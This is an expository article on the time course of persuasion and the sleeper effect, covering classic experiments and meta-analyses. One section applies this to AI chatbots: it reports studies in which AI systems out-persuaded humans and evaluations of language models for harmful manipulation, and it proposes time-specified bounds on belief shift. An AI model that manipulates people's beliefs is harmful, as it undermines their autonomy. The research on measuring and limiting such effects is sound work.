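# How persuasion fades, lasts or grows over time, and what this means for guarantees against manipulation

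## How the fading and growth of persuasion are measured

Persuasion is the change that a message makes in what people believe or favour. Most experiments measure it within minutes. A smaller number of studies, beginning with research on US Army films in the Second World War, measure people again days or months later to see how much of the change remains. The same question now arises for AI systems. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and some of those conversations shift political views.

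Suppose a town is about to vote on a tram line, and the council sends some households a poster and others a letter. On the day of delivery, each raises average support for the tram by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with households that received nothing. A week later the poster's effect is gone, but the letter's is still 10 points after two months. A survey taken only on delivery day would not have shown this difference.

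Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, describes an experiment by de Vreese in which news about the political strategy behind EU enlargement raised cynicism by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, compared with news about the issues. A week later the difference was 0.02. Tewksbury and colleagues had people read a news story for or against regulating hog farms. The gap in support between the two groups was 24.1 percentage points immediately afterward and 25.2 three weeks later. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a study of climate messages, found that one message and three messages persuaded about equally at first. After a week, 32% of the effect remained for one message and 83% for three, but by eight weeks this difference had disappeared.

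### The effect on a given day

The *persuasive effect at time t* is the difference, t days after a message, between the average belief or attitude of people who received it and the average of comparable people who did not:

E(t) = average among recipients on day t − average in the comparison group on day t

Random assignment makes the groups comparable because chance alone decides who gets the message. The *share remaining* is the effect at a follow-up divided by the effect measured immediately, E(t) / E(0). The *half-life* is the time an effect takes to fall to half its size.

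In a recent example, Hackenburg and colleagues had people in the UK rate a policy, discuss it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rate it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the policy again. Among these participants, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (14% remaining), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (5% remaining).

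The comparison group has to answer again at every follow-up, because opinions also change for reasons other than the message. Suppose that on delivery day the letter households average 60 and the others 50, and that news of cost overruns then lowers everyone's score by 6 points. Two months later the averages are 54 and 44. The letter's effect is still 10 points, but anyone who surveyed only the letter households would think 6 of those points had faded. If the news had been good, they would think the effect had grown. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, therefore accept a rise in persuasion as an absolute sleeper effect, the strict form of delayed growth, only if it exceeds any rise among people who never got the message.

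The share of an effect that remains at follow-up is easy to misread. Coppock, who ran 18 experiments with a follow-up after about ten days, warns that the share becomes unstable when the immediate effect is small, because the later effect is then divided by a number close to zero. One of his experiments, on national and ethnic identity, gave a share of 99% with a standard error of 114 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be useful. A share slightly above 100% need not mean that the effect grew. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a share of 102% two weeks after a conversation with an AI system, but a direct test found no difference between the immediate and the later effect.

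The ratio also cannot show whether individuals stayed persuaded. Coppock imagines a message that shifts half its recipients at once, but by the follow-up they have returned to their original views and the other half have shifted instead. The average is the same on both dates, so the share remaining is 100%, even though nobody who shifted at first stayed persuaded.

Some people also drop out before the second survey. If they are mainly the ones the message annoyed, its effect will seem to last longer than it does. Coppock therefore calculates both the immediate and the later effect only among people who came back, assuming that the message did not change who came back. Hackenburg and colleagues found similar return rates after AI and human conversations. The AI systems' advantage over the humans held when the researchers reweighted the data and made less favourable assumptions about the missing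 people.

How long persuasion appears to last depends on which outcome researchers measure, as well as when they measure it. *Knowledge Persists, Opinions Drift* reports a three-wave experiment on the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law. Giving people facts about the law made their beliefs about it more accurate for a relatively long time, but the shift in their opinion of it typically vanished within a few weeks.

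### Four shapes over time

Two surveys give two points, and many curves pass through two points. Four of them matter most for persuasion.

**Exponential decay.** The effect loses the same fraction of itself every day:

E(t) = E(0) × e^(−kt)

Here e is about 2.718 and k sets how fast the effect fades. The half-life is 0.69 divided by k, and only this shape of decay has the same half-life at every stage. An effect of 10 points with a half-life of a week falls to 5 points after one week, 2.5 after two and 1.25 after three.

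**Power-law decay.** The effect drops steeply at first and then ever more slowly:

E(t) = E(0) × (1 + t)^(−d)

A larger d means faster fading. With d = 1, the effect falls to a half after one day, a quarter by day 3 and an eighth by day 7, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before.

The choice between these two curves can change the estimated half-life, so a half-life is of little use unless the curve is reported with it. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, fitted both curves to the same data on television advertising in the 2000 US presidential election. The exponential curve gave a half-life of 11 days and the power law gave 2 days. Yet by the sixth week the power law had more of the effect remaining, about 10% compared with about 5% on the exponential curve. The two fitted almost equally well, with log-likelihoods (a measure of fit) of −7,831.6 and −7,830.5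 across 12,467 respondents. Hill and colleagues preferred the curves with a steep start and a long tail, partly because an analysis that assumed no formula had shown the same pattern.

**Decay to a lasting remainder.** Part of the effect fades and part stays:

E(t) = R + (E(0) − R) × e^(−kt)

R is the part of the effect that stays. The best illustration is one of Coppock's experiments, in which people read newspaper opinion pieces and answered questions immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days. The share of the initial effect remaining was 52% at 10 days and 50% at 30. An exponential curve through the 10-day figure would have predicted 14% at 30 days, and a power law 39%. An R of about half the initial effect fits far better. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, estimated that such pieces initially shifted opinion by roughly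 half a point on a seven-point scale and found that the effects persisted for at least a month. "Lasting" can only mean lasting until the final survey. If R is more than half of E(0), the effect has no half-life, because it never falls to half its initial size.

**A rise followed by a fall.** This can happen when a message arrives with a *discounting cue*, which is information that gives people a reason to reject it, such as an untrustworthy source. Kumkale and Albarracín describe an account by Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues in which message and cue act like two communications that pull in opposite directions and fade at different rates. With an exponential for each, the account becomes:

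E(t) = M × e^(−at) − C × e^(−bt)

M is the initial effect of the message, C is the initial opposing effect of the cue, and a and b are the rates at which they fade. If the cue fades faster (b larger than a) and is strong enough at the start, the net effect rises before it falls. For example, if both start at 10 points and the message has a half-life of 60 days and the cue 7 days, the net effect is zero on the first day, peaks at about 6.7 points around day 25 and falls to 2.5 points by day 120. Experimenters have produced this delayed growth only under particular conditions.

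A very strong cue may at first make recipients less favorable to the message's position than the comparison group. If they later return to that group's level, the rise is only a backlash wearing off. Kumkale and Albarracín call this a nonpersisting boomerang effect and do not count it as a sleeper effect.

### One update of one belief

These curves show averages over many people. The usual model for a single belief is Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

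Suppose a resident thinks it 50% likely that the tram would shorten journeys. She then learns that a trial run went well. Trials go well 80% of the time when a tram line would shorten journeys and 20% of the time when it would not. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 80 / 20 = 4. Among 100 towns in the same position, the tram would shorten journeys in 50, and the trial would go well in 40 of those. The trial would also go well in 10 of the 50 towns where the tram would not shorten journeys. The tram would therefore shorten journeys in 40 of the 50 towns with a good trial, so her new probability should be 80%.

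The same step is shorter in odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Multiply by 4 and the odds are 4 to 1, which is 80%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The *log-odds* of a claim are the logarithm of the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new log-odds = old log-odds + logarithm of the likelihood ratio

1.39 = 0 + 1.39

On this scale, a given piece of evidence always adds the same amount, whatever the person believed before, but the gain in percentage points depends on the starting belief. A neighbour who was already 95% sure would go from odds of 19 to 1 to odds of 76 to 1, or 98.7%, and so gain under 4 points, compared with the undecided resident's 30. The choice of scale also affects how much of the change appears to last. If the resident later slips back from 80% to 65%, she has kept 50% of her change in percentage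 points but only 45% of it in log-odds.

Nothing in the equation refers to time, and whether people's updates last as the simple rule implies is a separate question.

### What a guarantee against manipulation compares

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. Developers can look for it in what a system does (lying, flattering, playing on fear) or in what happens to the people who talk to it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested a Google model on 10,101 people and found that how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often it changed beliefs or behaviour. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which studied 1,035 conversations, likewise found that methods for detecting manipulative tactics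 did not correlate with the size of the shift in belief, and it recommends auditing the shift itself.

A *manipulation guarantee* takes up that recommendation. It is a proved or statistically supported bound on how far a system may move people's beliefs or choices, relative to a *reference condition*, which is what the person would have met instead of the system's message. For an average belief it has the form:

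size of E(t) ≤ limit

"Statistically supported" means that the limit has to cover the uncertainty of the estimate. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems' remaining effect was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. That result could support a limit of 3.5 points on the average effect at that date, but not a limit of 2. A limit on the average does not limit the effect on any one person, who may have moved much further.

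The measured effect of a persuasive system depends on what it is compared with. One option is the person's own opinion before the conversation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people also change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good for them, as when a news service keeps somebody informed. They discuss estimating instead how the person would have shifted naturally without the system. Experiments use more practical comparisons. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion with a neutral chat, while Akbulut and colleagues compared it with a set of static information cards that themselves favoured one side. If a system moves people 12 points further than a neutral chat would, and one-sided cards move them 9 points further, the system's effect is 12 points relative to the chat and 3 relative to the cards,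 and both figures are correct.

The choice of reference condition also matters for the main objection to bounding effects, which is that honest persuasion moves people too. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. Using accurate and balanced information as the reference condition would account for what a person would have learned anyway, but it would not show whether the remaining change came from trickery or from a better explanation.

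Even with the reference condition fixed, a developer's promise of "no more than 5 points" is not definite until it states when the effect is measured. Of the tram messages, the poster and the letter both exceed this limit on delivery day, but a week later only the letter does. The message with the distrusted source has no effect on the first day, exceeds the limit on day 25 and is back within it by day 120. Published evaluations differ widely in their timing. Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs straight after the interaction, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured them both then and months later. Repeated use complicates the guarantee further, because Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows in a mathematical model that limiting an adviser's influence to a small amount at each step can still allow a large total loss over a long relationship.

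## The sleeper effect from its discovery to the failed replications, 1949 to 1974

In 1942 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra for films that would explain to recruits why they were fighting. Capra made seven documentaries called *Why We Fight*, and hundreds of thousands of Americans watched them in training. The army asked some of its psychologists to find out whether the films worked. They found that some opinions had shifted more nine weeks after a film than five days after it. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield reported this in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949) and called it the sleeper effect.

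### The army film study

The film was *The Battle of Britain*, about Germany's failure to conquer Britain after the fall of France. Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, report that the researchers matched army companies on age, region of birth and army test scores, then showed the film to some companies and not to others. They presented the questionnaire as a general opinion survey and added unrelated questions to hide its purpose. The men answered anonymously in their mess halls, about 50 at a time, with no officers present. About 4,200 soldiers took part, half of whom saw the film. The first follow-up came within a week, and part of the sample answered nine weeks after the film.

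Within a week, the film had taught the soldiers a good deal but changed their attitudes little. When asked why German bombers had failed to destroy British planes on the ground, 78% of the soldiers who saw the film correctly answered that the British had scattered the planes around the edges of the airfields, compared with 21% of those who hadn't seen it. Similarly, 70% of viewers credited British resistance for the Nazis' failure to conquer Britain, compared with 48% of the others. But the groups differed by only 7 percentage points on whether the British were doing all they could to help win the war. The film also had little effect on the soldiers' willingness to fight. Among viewers, 41% preferred to join the fighting overseas, compared with 38% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

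By nine weeks, the soldiers had forgotten facts at a normal rate, but some of the changes in their opinions had not faded and a few had grown, according to a June 1949 essay in the bulletin of the Social Science Research Council, which sponsored the book. Kumkale and Albarracín add that the gap between viewers and non-viewers was larger at nine weeks than at five days, and that the rise among viewers was statistically significant. According to a popular account, PsyBlog's *Sleeper Effect In Psychology*, viewers showed little extra sympathy for the British after five days but had softened towards them by nine weeks.

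The weakness of this result is how it was selected. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) point out in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* that the original researchers reported the rise for only some of their opinion questions and gave no rule, fixed in advance, for which opinions should grow. Suppose a survey has 40 questions and no opinion really changes between the two dates. A test with a 5% error rate will still flag about two questions, and on average one of those will show a rise. A rise on questions picked out afterwards is therefore a reason to run another study.

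### From forgetting the source to not thinking of it

Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield offered four explanations. According to *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988), the one that shaped later research was the *forgetting hypothesis*, that people forget where they learned something sooner than what they learned. A soldier who suspects the army of propaganda resists the film's arguments at first. Weeks later he remembers the arguments but not who made them, so he no longer has his reason for resisting. If this hypothesis is right, the effect should be most likely where the content "was very well presented but where the source was suspect".

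The army study could not test the idea, because every viewer saw the same film from the same source. Few viewers distrusted the film. Lowery and De Fleur report that 65% thought *The Battle of Britain* gave a true picture, 33% thought it essentially true though sometimes one-sided, and 2% thought it untrue or dishonest. Viewers who took the film for propaganda changed their opinions less than those who thought its purpose was to inform. But Hovland and Weiss (1951) observed in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* that people who suspect propaganda may be harder for any film or newspaper to persuade.

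Hovland and Weiss therefore gave history students at Yale identical articles and changed only the source named at the end. Each student read four articles, on whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription, whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Half the articles named a source the students trusted and half named one they did not. The submarine article, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

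The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately after and, without warning, four weeks later. Only 61 attended all three sessions, which gave 244 cases, half for each type of source. The figures below are the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position minus the percentage in which a student moved away. The four-week figures are the sum of the immediate and later changes.

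| Topic | Trusted source, immediately | Trusted source, four weeks | Distrusted source, immediately | Distrusted source, four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | 22.6 | 16.1 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Submarines | 36.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 13.9 |
| Steel | 22.9 | 11.5 | −3.8 | 11.5 |
| Cinemas | 12.9 | 3.2 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| All topics | 23.0 | 12.3 | 6.6 | 13.9 |

At first the trusted sources persuaded far more than the distrusted ones. After four weeks the two were almost level, because the trusted sources' effect had shrunk and the distrusted sources' effect had grown. Students learned about as much from a distrusted source such as *Pravda* as from a trusted one such as Oppenheimer, but they were slower to accept what the distrusted source said. On a four-question quiz they averaged 3.4 correct answers after a trusted source and 3.3 after a distrusted one, and four weeks later the averages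 were 2.6 and 2.7.

The table is weaker evidence of delayed persuasion than it appears. The rise from 6.6 to 13.9 amounts to nine more cases out of 122. Hovland and Weiss's significance test showed that the effects of the two types of source had changed differently, but not that the distrusted sources had become more persuasive. They also had no comparison group of students who read nothing on the topic, so news during those four weeks could account for part of the change. As the hypothesis predicts, the gains were largest on the topics where the distrusted source had at first persuaded least. But small groups that happen to score low on one test also tend to score higher on the next, and these groups had only 26 to 36 cases each.

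The students' memory for the sources raised more problems for the forgetting hypothesis. A sleeper effect should appear in those who distrusted the source and did not already hold its view. Immediately after reading, 93% of these students could name the source, and four weeks later 55% still could. That was the lowest figure for any group, which gives the hypothesis some support, but most of these students had not forgotten. Hovland and Weiss also found no clear difference in memory for the source among the few whose agreement had risen late.

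They replaced the forgetting explanation with what later researchers called the *dissociation hypothesis*. On this view, people may still know who wrote a message, but the name no longer comes to mind when they think about the subject. Suppose a resident reads a leaflet in favour of the tram and sees that the company hoping to build it wrote the leaflet. A month later, she can still tell a friend who wrote it if asked. But if a pollster asks whether she supports the tram, she thinks of shorter journeys and not of the company, so she doesn't discount the argument.

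If the hypothesis is right and people still have the source in memory, reminding them of it at the follow-up should make them discount the message again. Herbert Kelman and Hovland published a test of this prediction in 1953. According to Gillig and Greenwald, who accept the finding, the difference in influence between trusted and distrusted sources has largely gone a few weeks after a message, and a reminder of the message and its source brings it back. This result does not decide between forgetting and dissociation, since a reminder would also work on somebody who had forgotten the source. The evidence against forgetting is that the students could still name the source.

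### A gap that closes without any growth

Kelman and Hovland's result concerns the gap in persuasion between a trusted and a distrusted source, which can close without either message becoming more persuasive. Later reviewers therefore distinguished the absolute sleeper effect, in which persuasion by the distrusted source grows, from a *relative sleeper effect*, in which it fades less than persuasion by the trusted source.

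Suppose a message from a trusted source raises support for the tram by 12 points at first and by 6 points a month later, compared with households that received no message. The table shows three ways the effect of the same message might change over time when it comes from a distrusted source.

| Course of the distrusted source's effect | First day | A month later | Gap from trusted source, first day | Gap a month later |
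|---|---|---|---|---|
| It grows (absolute) | 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| It stays level (relative only) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| It halves (relative only) | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

In the bottom row, both effects fade by half and so does the gap between them. This needs no special theory, because any two effects with the same half-life would do the same. A statistical test for whether the two sources changed by different amounts could come out positive for every row, but only in the top row would a measurement on the first day understate the message's later influence.

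Experimenters after 1949 mostly ran that test. Gillig and Greenwald reviewed the laboratory studies, including those by Hovland and Weiss and by Kelman and Hovland, and found that none had reported a statistically significant rise for a distrusted source. The studies had found a small rise or none for the distrusted source and a large fall for a trusted one, and had called this combination a sleeper effect. Pratkanis and colleagues note that Walter Weiss argued in 1953 for making the difference between sources the criterion. The original meaning survived in textbooks, and about three quarters of the recent survey texts on Gillig and Greenwald's own shelves presented the effect as established.

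### The failed replications

Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald originally wanted to compare two ways of resisting a message, not to challenge the sleeper effect. People could argue against the message's content or dismiss it because of its source. Gillig and Greenwald expected the second kind of resistance to wear off sooner, and they needed a sleeper effect to study the difference. When the effect did not appear, they tried again, and finding it gradually became the purpose of the work.

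In all, they ran seven versions of the experiment and analysed data from 656 people. Participants watched a videotaped message against the widespread use of penicillin, against routine annual medical check-ups or in favour of very large doses of vitamin C. The researchers chose these topics because few people have arguments ready about them. In the first two versions, the distrusted speaker was a "nature therapist" hostile to modern medicine, and the trusted one was a leading medical researcher. In later versions, the researchers instead warned people that the message might not rest on facts. Half the participants heard a set of counterarguments beforehand. Everyone included in the analysis of change over time rated their agreement on 15-point scales soon after the message and again 10 to 14 days later.

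The first three versions included both trusted and distrusted sources. Among people who had heard no counterarguments, agreement with the trusted source fell significantly, while agreement with the distrusted source rose by no more than chance could easily explain. The difference between the two changes was significant, and that difference counted as a sleeper effect by the looser criterion of earlier studies. But when Gillig and Greenwald pooled the distrusted-source groups from all seven versions, about 270 people, average agreement hardly changed. They calculated that their test had a 95% chance of detecting a true rise of half a point on the 15-point scale.

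Agreement rose in only one of the seven versions, the vitamin C message, and only because an initial backlash faded. The message had at first left people less favourable to large doses than a comparison group that had not heard it, and their agreement was still below that group's at the second survey. Including this version in the pooled data should have made it easier for Gillig and Greenwald to find a rise. Without it, agreement fell slightly.

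Participants had discounted the message as intended. In groups that wrote down the thoughts they had while listening instead of rating their opinions, a trusted source drew about twice as many agreeing thoughts as a distrusted one. Yet the expected growth in persuasion did not appear during follow-ups of up to two weeks. Gillig and Greenwald concluded that ordinary fading of the trusted source's effect could account for the earlier findings. They added that dissociation might well be real, but that it does not require persuasion to increase.

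Capon and Hulbert (1973) had reached a similar conclusion in *The Sleeper Effect*, a review of the published research. The effect appeared only in studies with restrictive designs, and then only in some personality subgroups. These subgroups raise the same doubt as the selected questions in the army study, because a researcher who divides people in enough ways will find a rise somewhere by chance. According to Kumkale and Albarracín, Capon and Hulbert thought the effect so unreliable that researchers would do better to accept that it did not exist than to keep studying it.

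Gillig and Greenwald did not go quite that far. They wrote, "If the sleeper effect is alive, we do not know where it is living." They allowed that the effect might need conditions that nobody had yet created, and that messages might have other kinds of delayed effects, but they ruled out a robust effect of the kind the textbooks described.

### Whether the tests could have found it

The main reply came from a group around the psychologist Thomas Cook, who had helped to start the doubts. His unpublished 1971 review of 13 experiments had found little evidence of an absolute effect, and Gillig and Greenwald credited his unpublished work with first drawing attention to the lack of significant rises. But Cook and his colleagues argued that the failed experiments did not show the effect to be absent, because the dissociation hypothesis predicts a rise only in certain circumstances and the experiments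 had not shown that those circumstances held.

Pratkanis and colleagues list the four conditions that Charles Gruder, Cook and others published in 1978. The message must be able to change attitudes substantially by itself. The discounting cue must at first cancel that change completely. People must then stop connecting the cue with the message, and they must do so while the message still has some influence. If a message would not persuade anyone even without the cue, there is no suppressed effect that could appear later. If it persuades people despite the cue, much of its effect is already visible and has less room to grow.

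Gillig and Greenwald's calculation about a half-point rise does not answer this, because it gives the size of rise their experiment could detect, not the size the hypothesis predicted for their materials. Suppose one of their messages, with no cue, would have raised agreement by 3 points at first and by 0.3 points two weeks later. Even if every participant had stopped thinking about the source by then, agreement could have risen by only 0.3 points, which their test would probably have missed. To know the possible rise, an experimenter needs a group that gets the message without the cue and a group that gets no message, both measured at the start and at the follow-up. Only one of Gillig and Greenwald's seven versions included a group that heard the message with no source named. They used the no-message groups chiefly to check for backlash and left them out of their published graphs, which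 therefore do not show how much persuasion the cue had suppressed.

Cook's reply weakens the case for the null hypothesis but provides no evidence for the effect. It also lets a defender of the effect explain away any future failure by saying that people had not yet separated the message from its source, which is hard to observe directly. The other conditions are easier to test. Before looking for a rise, an experimenter can show that the message works alone and that the cue cancels it, and at the follow-up can show that the message alone still has an effect. When later experimenters, beginning with Gruder and Cook's group in 1978, designed studies to meet these requirements, some of them obtained an absolute sleeper effect.

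## The conditions for delayed persuasion, 1978 to the present

Cook's group had argued that nobody had yet tested the sleeper effect fairly, and then did so themselves. *Empirical tests of the absolute sleeper effect* (Gruder, 1978) reports two experiments in which persuasion grew over five or six weeks only when the group's conditions were met.

Students read a 1,000-word magazine article against the four-day working week and underlined its main arguments. They then saw a discounting cue, which in most versions was an editor's note saying the article's conclusion was false. The students rated how much they trusted the writer and gave their own opinion on the subject, which they gave again weeks later. For comparison, other students read the article without a cue or read nothing on the subject.

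The first experiment had 161 students and used a second article, which opposed a new law letting drivers turn right at a red light. The other experiment had 493 students and compared five cues on the working-week article. One cue used phrases such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe", which tend to make readers resist. Kumkale and Albarracín later expressed the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

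| Article and cue | Effect at first, compared with no message | Change by the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Working week, editor's note (first experiment) | −0.01 | +0.44 |
| Right turns, editor's note (first experiment) | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Working week, note calling the conclusion false | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Working week, pressuring phrases | 0.34 | +0.17 |
| Working week, note repeating the conclusion and calling it wrong | 0.15 | +0.23 |
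| Working week, pressuring phrases and the note that repeats the conclusion | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Working week, pressuring phrases and the note that does not repeat it | 0.07 | +0.44 |

Agreement rose most where the cue had at first cancelled nearly all of the article's effect, as the dissociation hypothesis predicts. Gruder reports a significant rise for three of the five cues in the second experiment, presumably the last three in the table. The weakest of these results is less certain, since Kumkale and Albarracín's 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.06 to 0.51. A larger limitation is that every significant rise came from the same article. The article on right turns produced none, but its cue had also failed to cancel the article's effect, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the topic or the cue explains this.

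### Seventeen experiments on the order of message and cue

Greenwald, whose work with Gillig had failed to find the effect, returned to it with Pratkanis and two other colleagues. They started from the idea that the effect was real but too small for ordinary experiments to detect. In 16 of their 17 experiments, people sat at a computer and read a long series of short messages, each with its own source. They gave their opinion of each topic either immediately or several screens later. This method could collect many observations from one person in an hour, but the delays lasted minutes rather than weeks.

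In the first four experiments, messages praised fictitious products. The source named above each message was either the manufacturer or *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. The manufacturer persuaded people less at first, and the magazine's advantage then shrank, but the manufacturer's influence never grew. The researchers then noticed that Gruder's students had read the discounting cue after the article, whereas most earlier experimenters had put it first. In their seventh experiment they moved the source to two screens after the message and found a significant rise in persuasion. The twelfth experiment repeated the seventh almost exactly but did not reproduce the rise.

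Later experiments tried to create the other conditions, with mixed results. Asking people to write down the best argument made the messages so persuasive that distrust of the source no longer reduced agreement. Asking people to rate each source's trustworthiness restored the initial resistance, which was followed by a weak rise in agreement, but people also resisted messages from sources they rated as trustworthy. Pratkanis and colleagues suspect that the rating question drew attention to the attempt to persuade. In the sixteenth experiment, four screens of warnings about unreliable sources led to strong resistance. Agreement then rose and fell again within the session.

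Across the 16 computer experiments, 5 of 26 tests showed a significant rise in agreement, and in 4 of those 5 the cue came after the message. When the researchers averaged all the tests, agreement rose slightly with the cue last and did not change reliably with the cue first or alongside the message. The rise averaged 0.065 on their index of trend, where they call 0.2 a small effect.

The seventeenth experiment gives stronger evidence because it used Gruder's article and a six-week delay. Of 400 students, the researchers reached 294 by telephone for what seemed to be an unrelated university survey. Students who read the editor's note after the article initially agreed about as much as students who had read nothing on the topic, and their agreement then rose significantly. With a 300-word version of the article, the rise was smaller and not significant. When the note came before the full article,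 students were moderately persuaded at once, and their agreement then fell slightly. Only 8.4% of the readers could recall what the note had said.

One result fits the theory poorly. The article without any cue lost much of its effect over the six weeks. By the test that Gruder's group had proposed, too little of that effect remained at the follow-up to allow a significant rise in persuasion in the group with the note, yet persuasion in that group did rise. Pratkanis and colleagues answer that the estimate for the article alone was imprecise, and that the upper end of its confidence interval was high enough to allow the rise. That is a fair reply, but it means the experiment did not confirm that the fourth condition held.

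### Two opposed effects that fade at different rates

Because order mattered, Pratkanis and colleagues replaced dissociation with *differential decay*, in which message and cue pull opinion in opposite directions and the cue's effect fades faster. The idea came from a 1959 study in which Norman Miller and Donald Campbell gave people two opposing messages in quick succession. The second had more influence on opinions measured immediately, while the first had more influence after a delay. Likewise, a cue that follows a message should be strong at first and fade quickly. A cue that comes first may instead lead people to argue with the message as they read it. This weakens the message and ties it to the cue in memory, so the two no longer fade separately.

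As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose a leaflet raises support for the tram by 8 points and this effect has a half-life of 6 weeks. A note at the end says that the company hoping to build the line paid for the leaflet. The note lowers support by 8 points, with a half-life of 1 week. After t weeks the net effect is:

E(t) = 8 × 0.5^(t/6) − 8 × 0.5^t

| Weeks | Leaflet | Note | Net effect |
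|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | −8.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.1 | −4.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6.3 | −2.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 5.7 | −1.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 4.0 | −0.1 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The net effect peaks at about 4.7 points near week 3. A researcher who surveyed people on the first day and at week 6 would report a sleeper effect, while one who surveyed them at weeks 3 and 6 would report ordinary fading. By week 6 the note makes almost no difference, since the leaflet alone would have an effect of 4.0 points.

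The same arithmetic shows why the cue has to be strong and has to fade faster than the message. If the note lowered support by only 4 points, the net effect would start at 4 and peak at about 5.4, a rise of 1.4 points instead of 4.7. If the note lowered support by 8 points but had a half-life of 6 weeks, like the message, the net effect would stay at zero.

Differential decay also fits the finding that many of Hovland and Weiss's students could still name the source. A student may remember that *Pravda* published the article even though this no longer lowers her opinion of it. The account also predicts that the order of the message and the cue should matter, which simple dissociation does not. But a defender of dissociation can say that a late cue is more easily separated from the message in memory, as Pratkanis and colleagues acknowledge. Kumkale and Albarracín add that experiments can't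 conclusively show whether a memory is lost or only hard to retrieve, which makes the competing accounts difficult to tell apart.

### What 72 sets of data show together

Kumkale and Albarracín gathered the research available by March 2003, which came to 72 independent data sets from 24 reports. They included only studies that measured persuasion at least twice after a message and whose cue had worked as intended. Most participants were American students, and the average delay was about two and a half weeks. The table gives the pooled change in agreement between the two measurements, in standard deviations.

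| Group | Sets of data | Change over time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message with a cue to accept it, such as a trusted source | 47 | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| Message with no cue | 17 | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 |
| Message with a discounting cue | 72 | +0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| No message | 13 | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 |

Ordinary messages lost influence, and those with trusted sources lost the most. Agreement with discounted messages rose slightly, but so did agreement among people who had received no message. Across all the studies, then, the sleeper effect was only relative. If the 0.08 rise in the no-message group reflects a general drift, the persuasive effect of discounted messages stayed level on average, while the effect fell by about 0.19 for messages without a cue and by about 0.29 for messages with a trusted source. These figures are rough because few studies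 had a no-message group and its drift could be zero.

The pooled figures show how many standard deviations of agreement people lost. They do not give a half-life or the share of the effect that remained, because the same loss could be a tenth of one message's effect and half of another's. They do show that at the later measurement, people who had read a message still agreed with it more than people who had not, whichever cue came with it.

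Most discounting cues had also failed to cancel the message's initial effect completely. In the 26 data sets that allowed a comparison, people who received a discounted message already agreed with it 0.19 standard deviations more than people who received no message. This helps to explain why the average rise was so small, and it rules out a general backlash as the source of the rise.

### When agreement rises

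The average hides real differences between studies, and Kumkale and Albarracín looked for what the studies with a rise in persuasion had in common. One factor was the initial strength of the message and the cue. The less a discounted message persuaded people at first, the more their agreement grew later. The same messages generally persuaded people when no cue was attached, so a low starting point suggested that a strong cue was suppressing the effect of a strong message.

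This relationship is partly a statistical artifact, because groups that score low at first by chance tend to score higher later. Kumkale and Albarracín themselves call it "perhaps a statistical necessity". Gruder's second experiment is better evidence because it varied the cue on purpose, and the stronger combinations produced the larger rises.

The order of the cue and the message also mattered, in combination with how able and motivated people were to think about the message. When the cue came first, the average change was close to zero regardless of ability or motivation. When it came last, agreement rose by 0.24 among people who had gone through the message more than once and by 0.11 among those who had seen it once. It rose by 0.25 among people who already knew a lot about the topic and by 0.05 among those who knew less. The rise was 0.26 on topics that affected participants personally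 and was not distinguishable from zero on other topics.

These patterns fit an account of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which attitudes last longer when people form them by thinking through arguments than when they rely on a quick signal such as who is speaking. If a reader thinks through an article and then learns that its author is unreliable, the arguments would influence the reader for longer than the doubt about the author.

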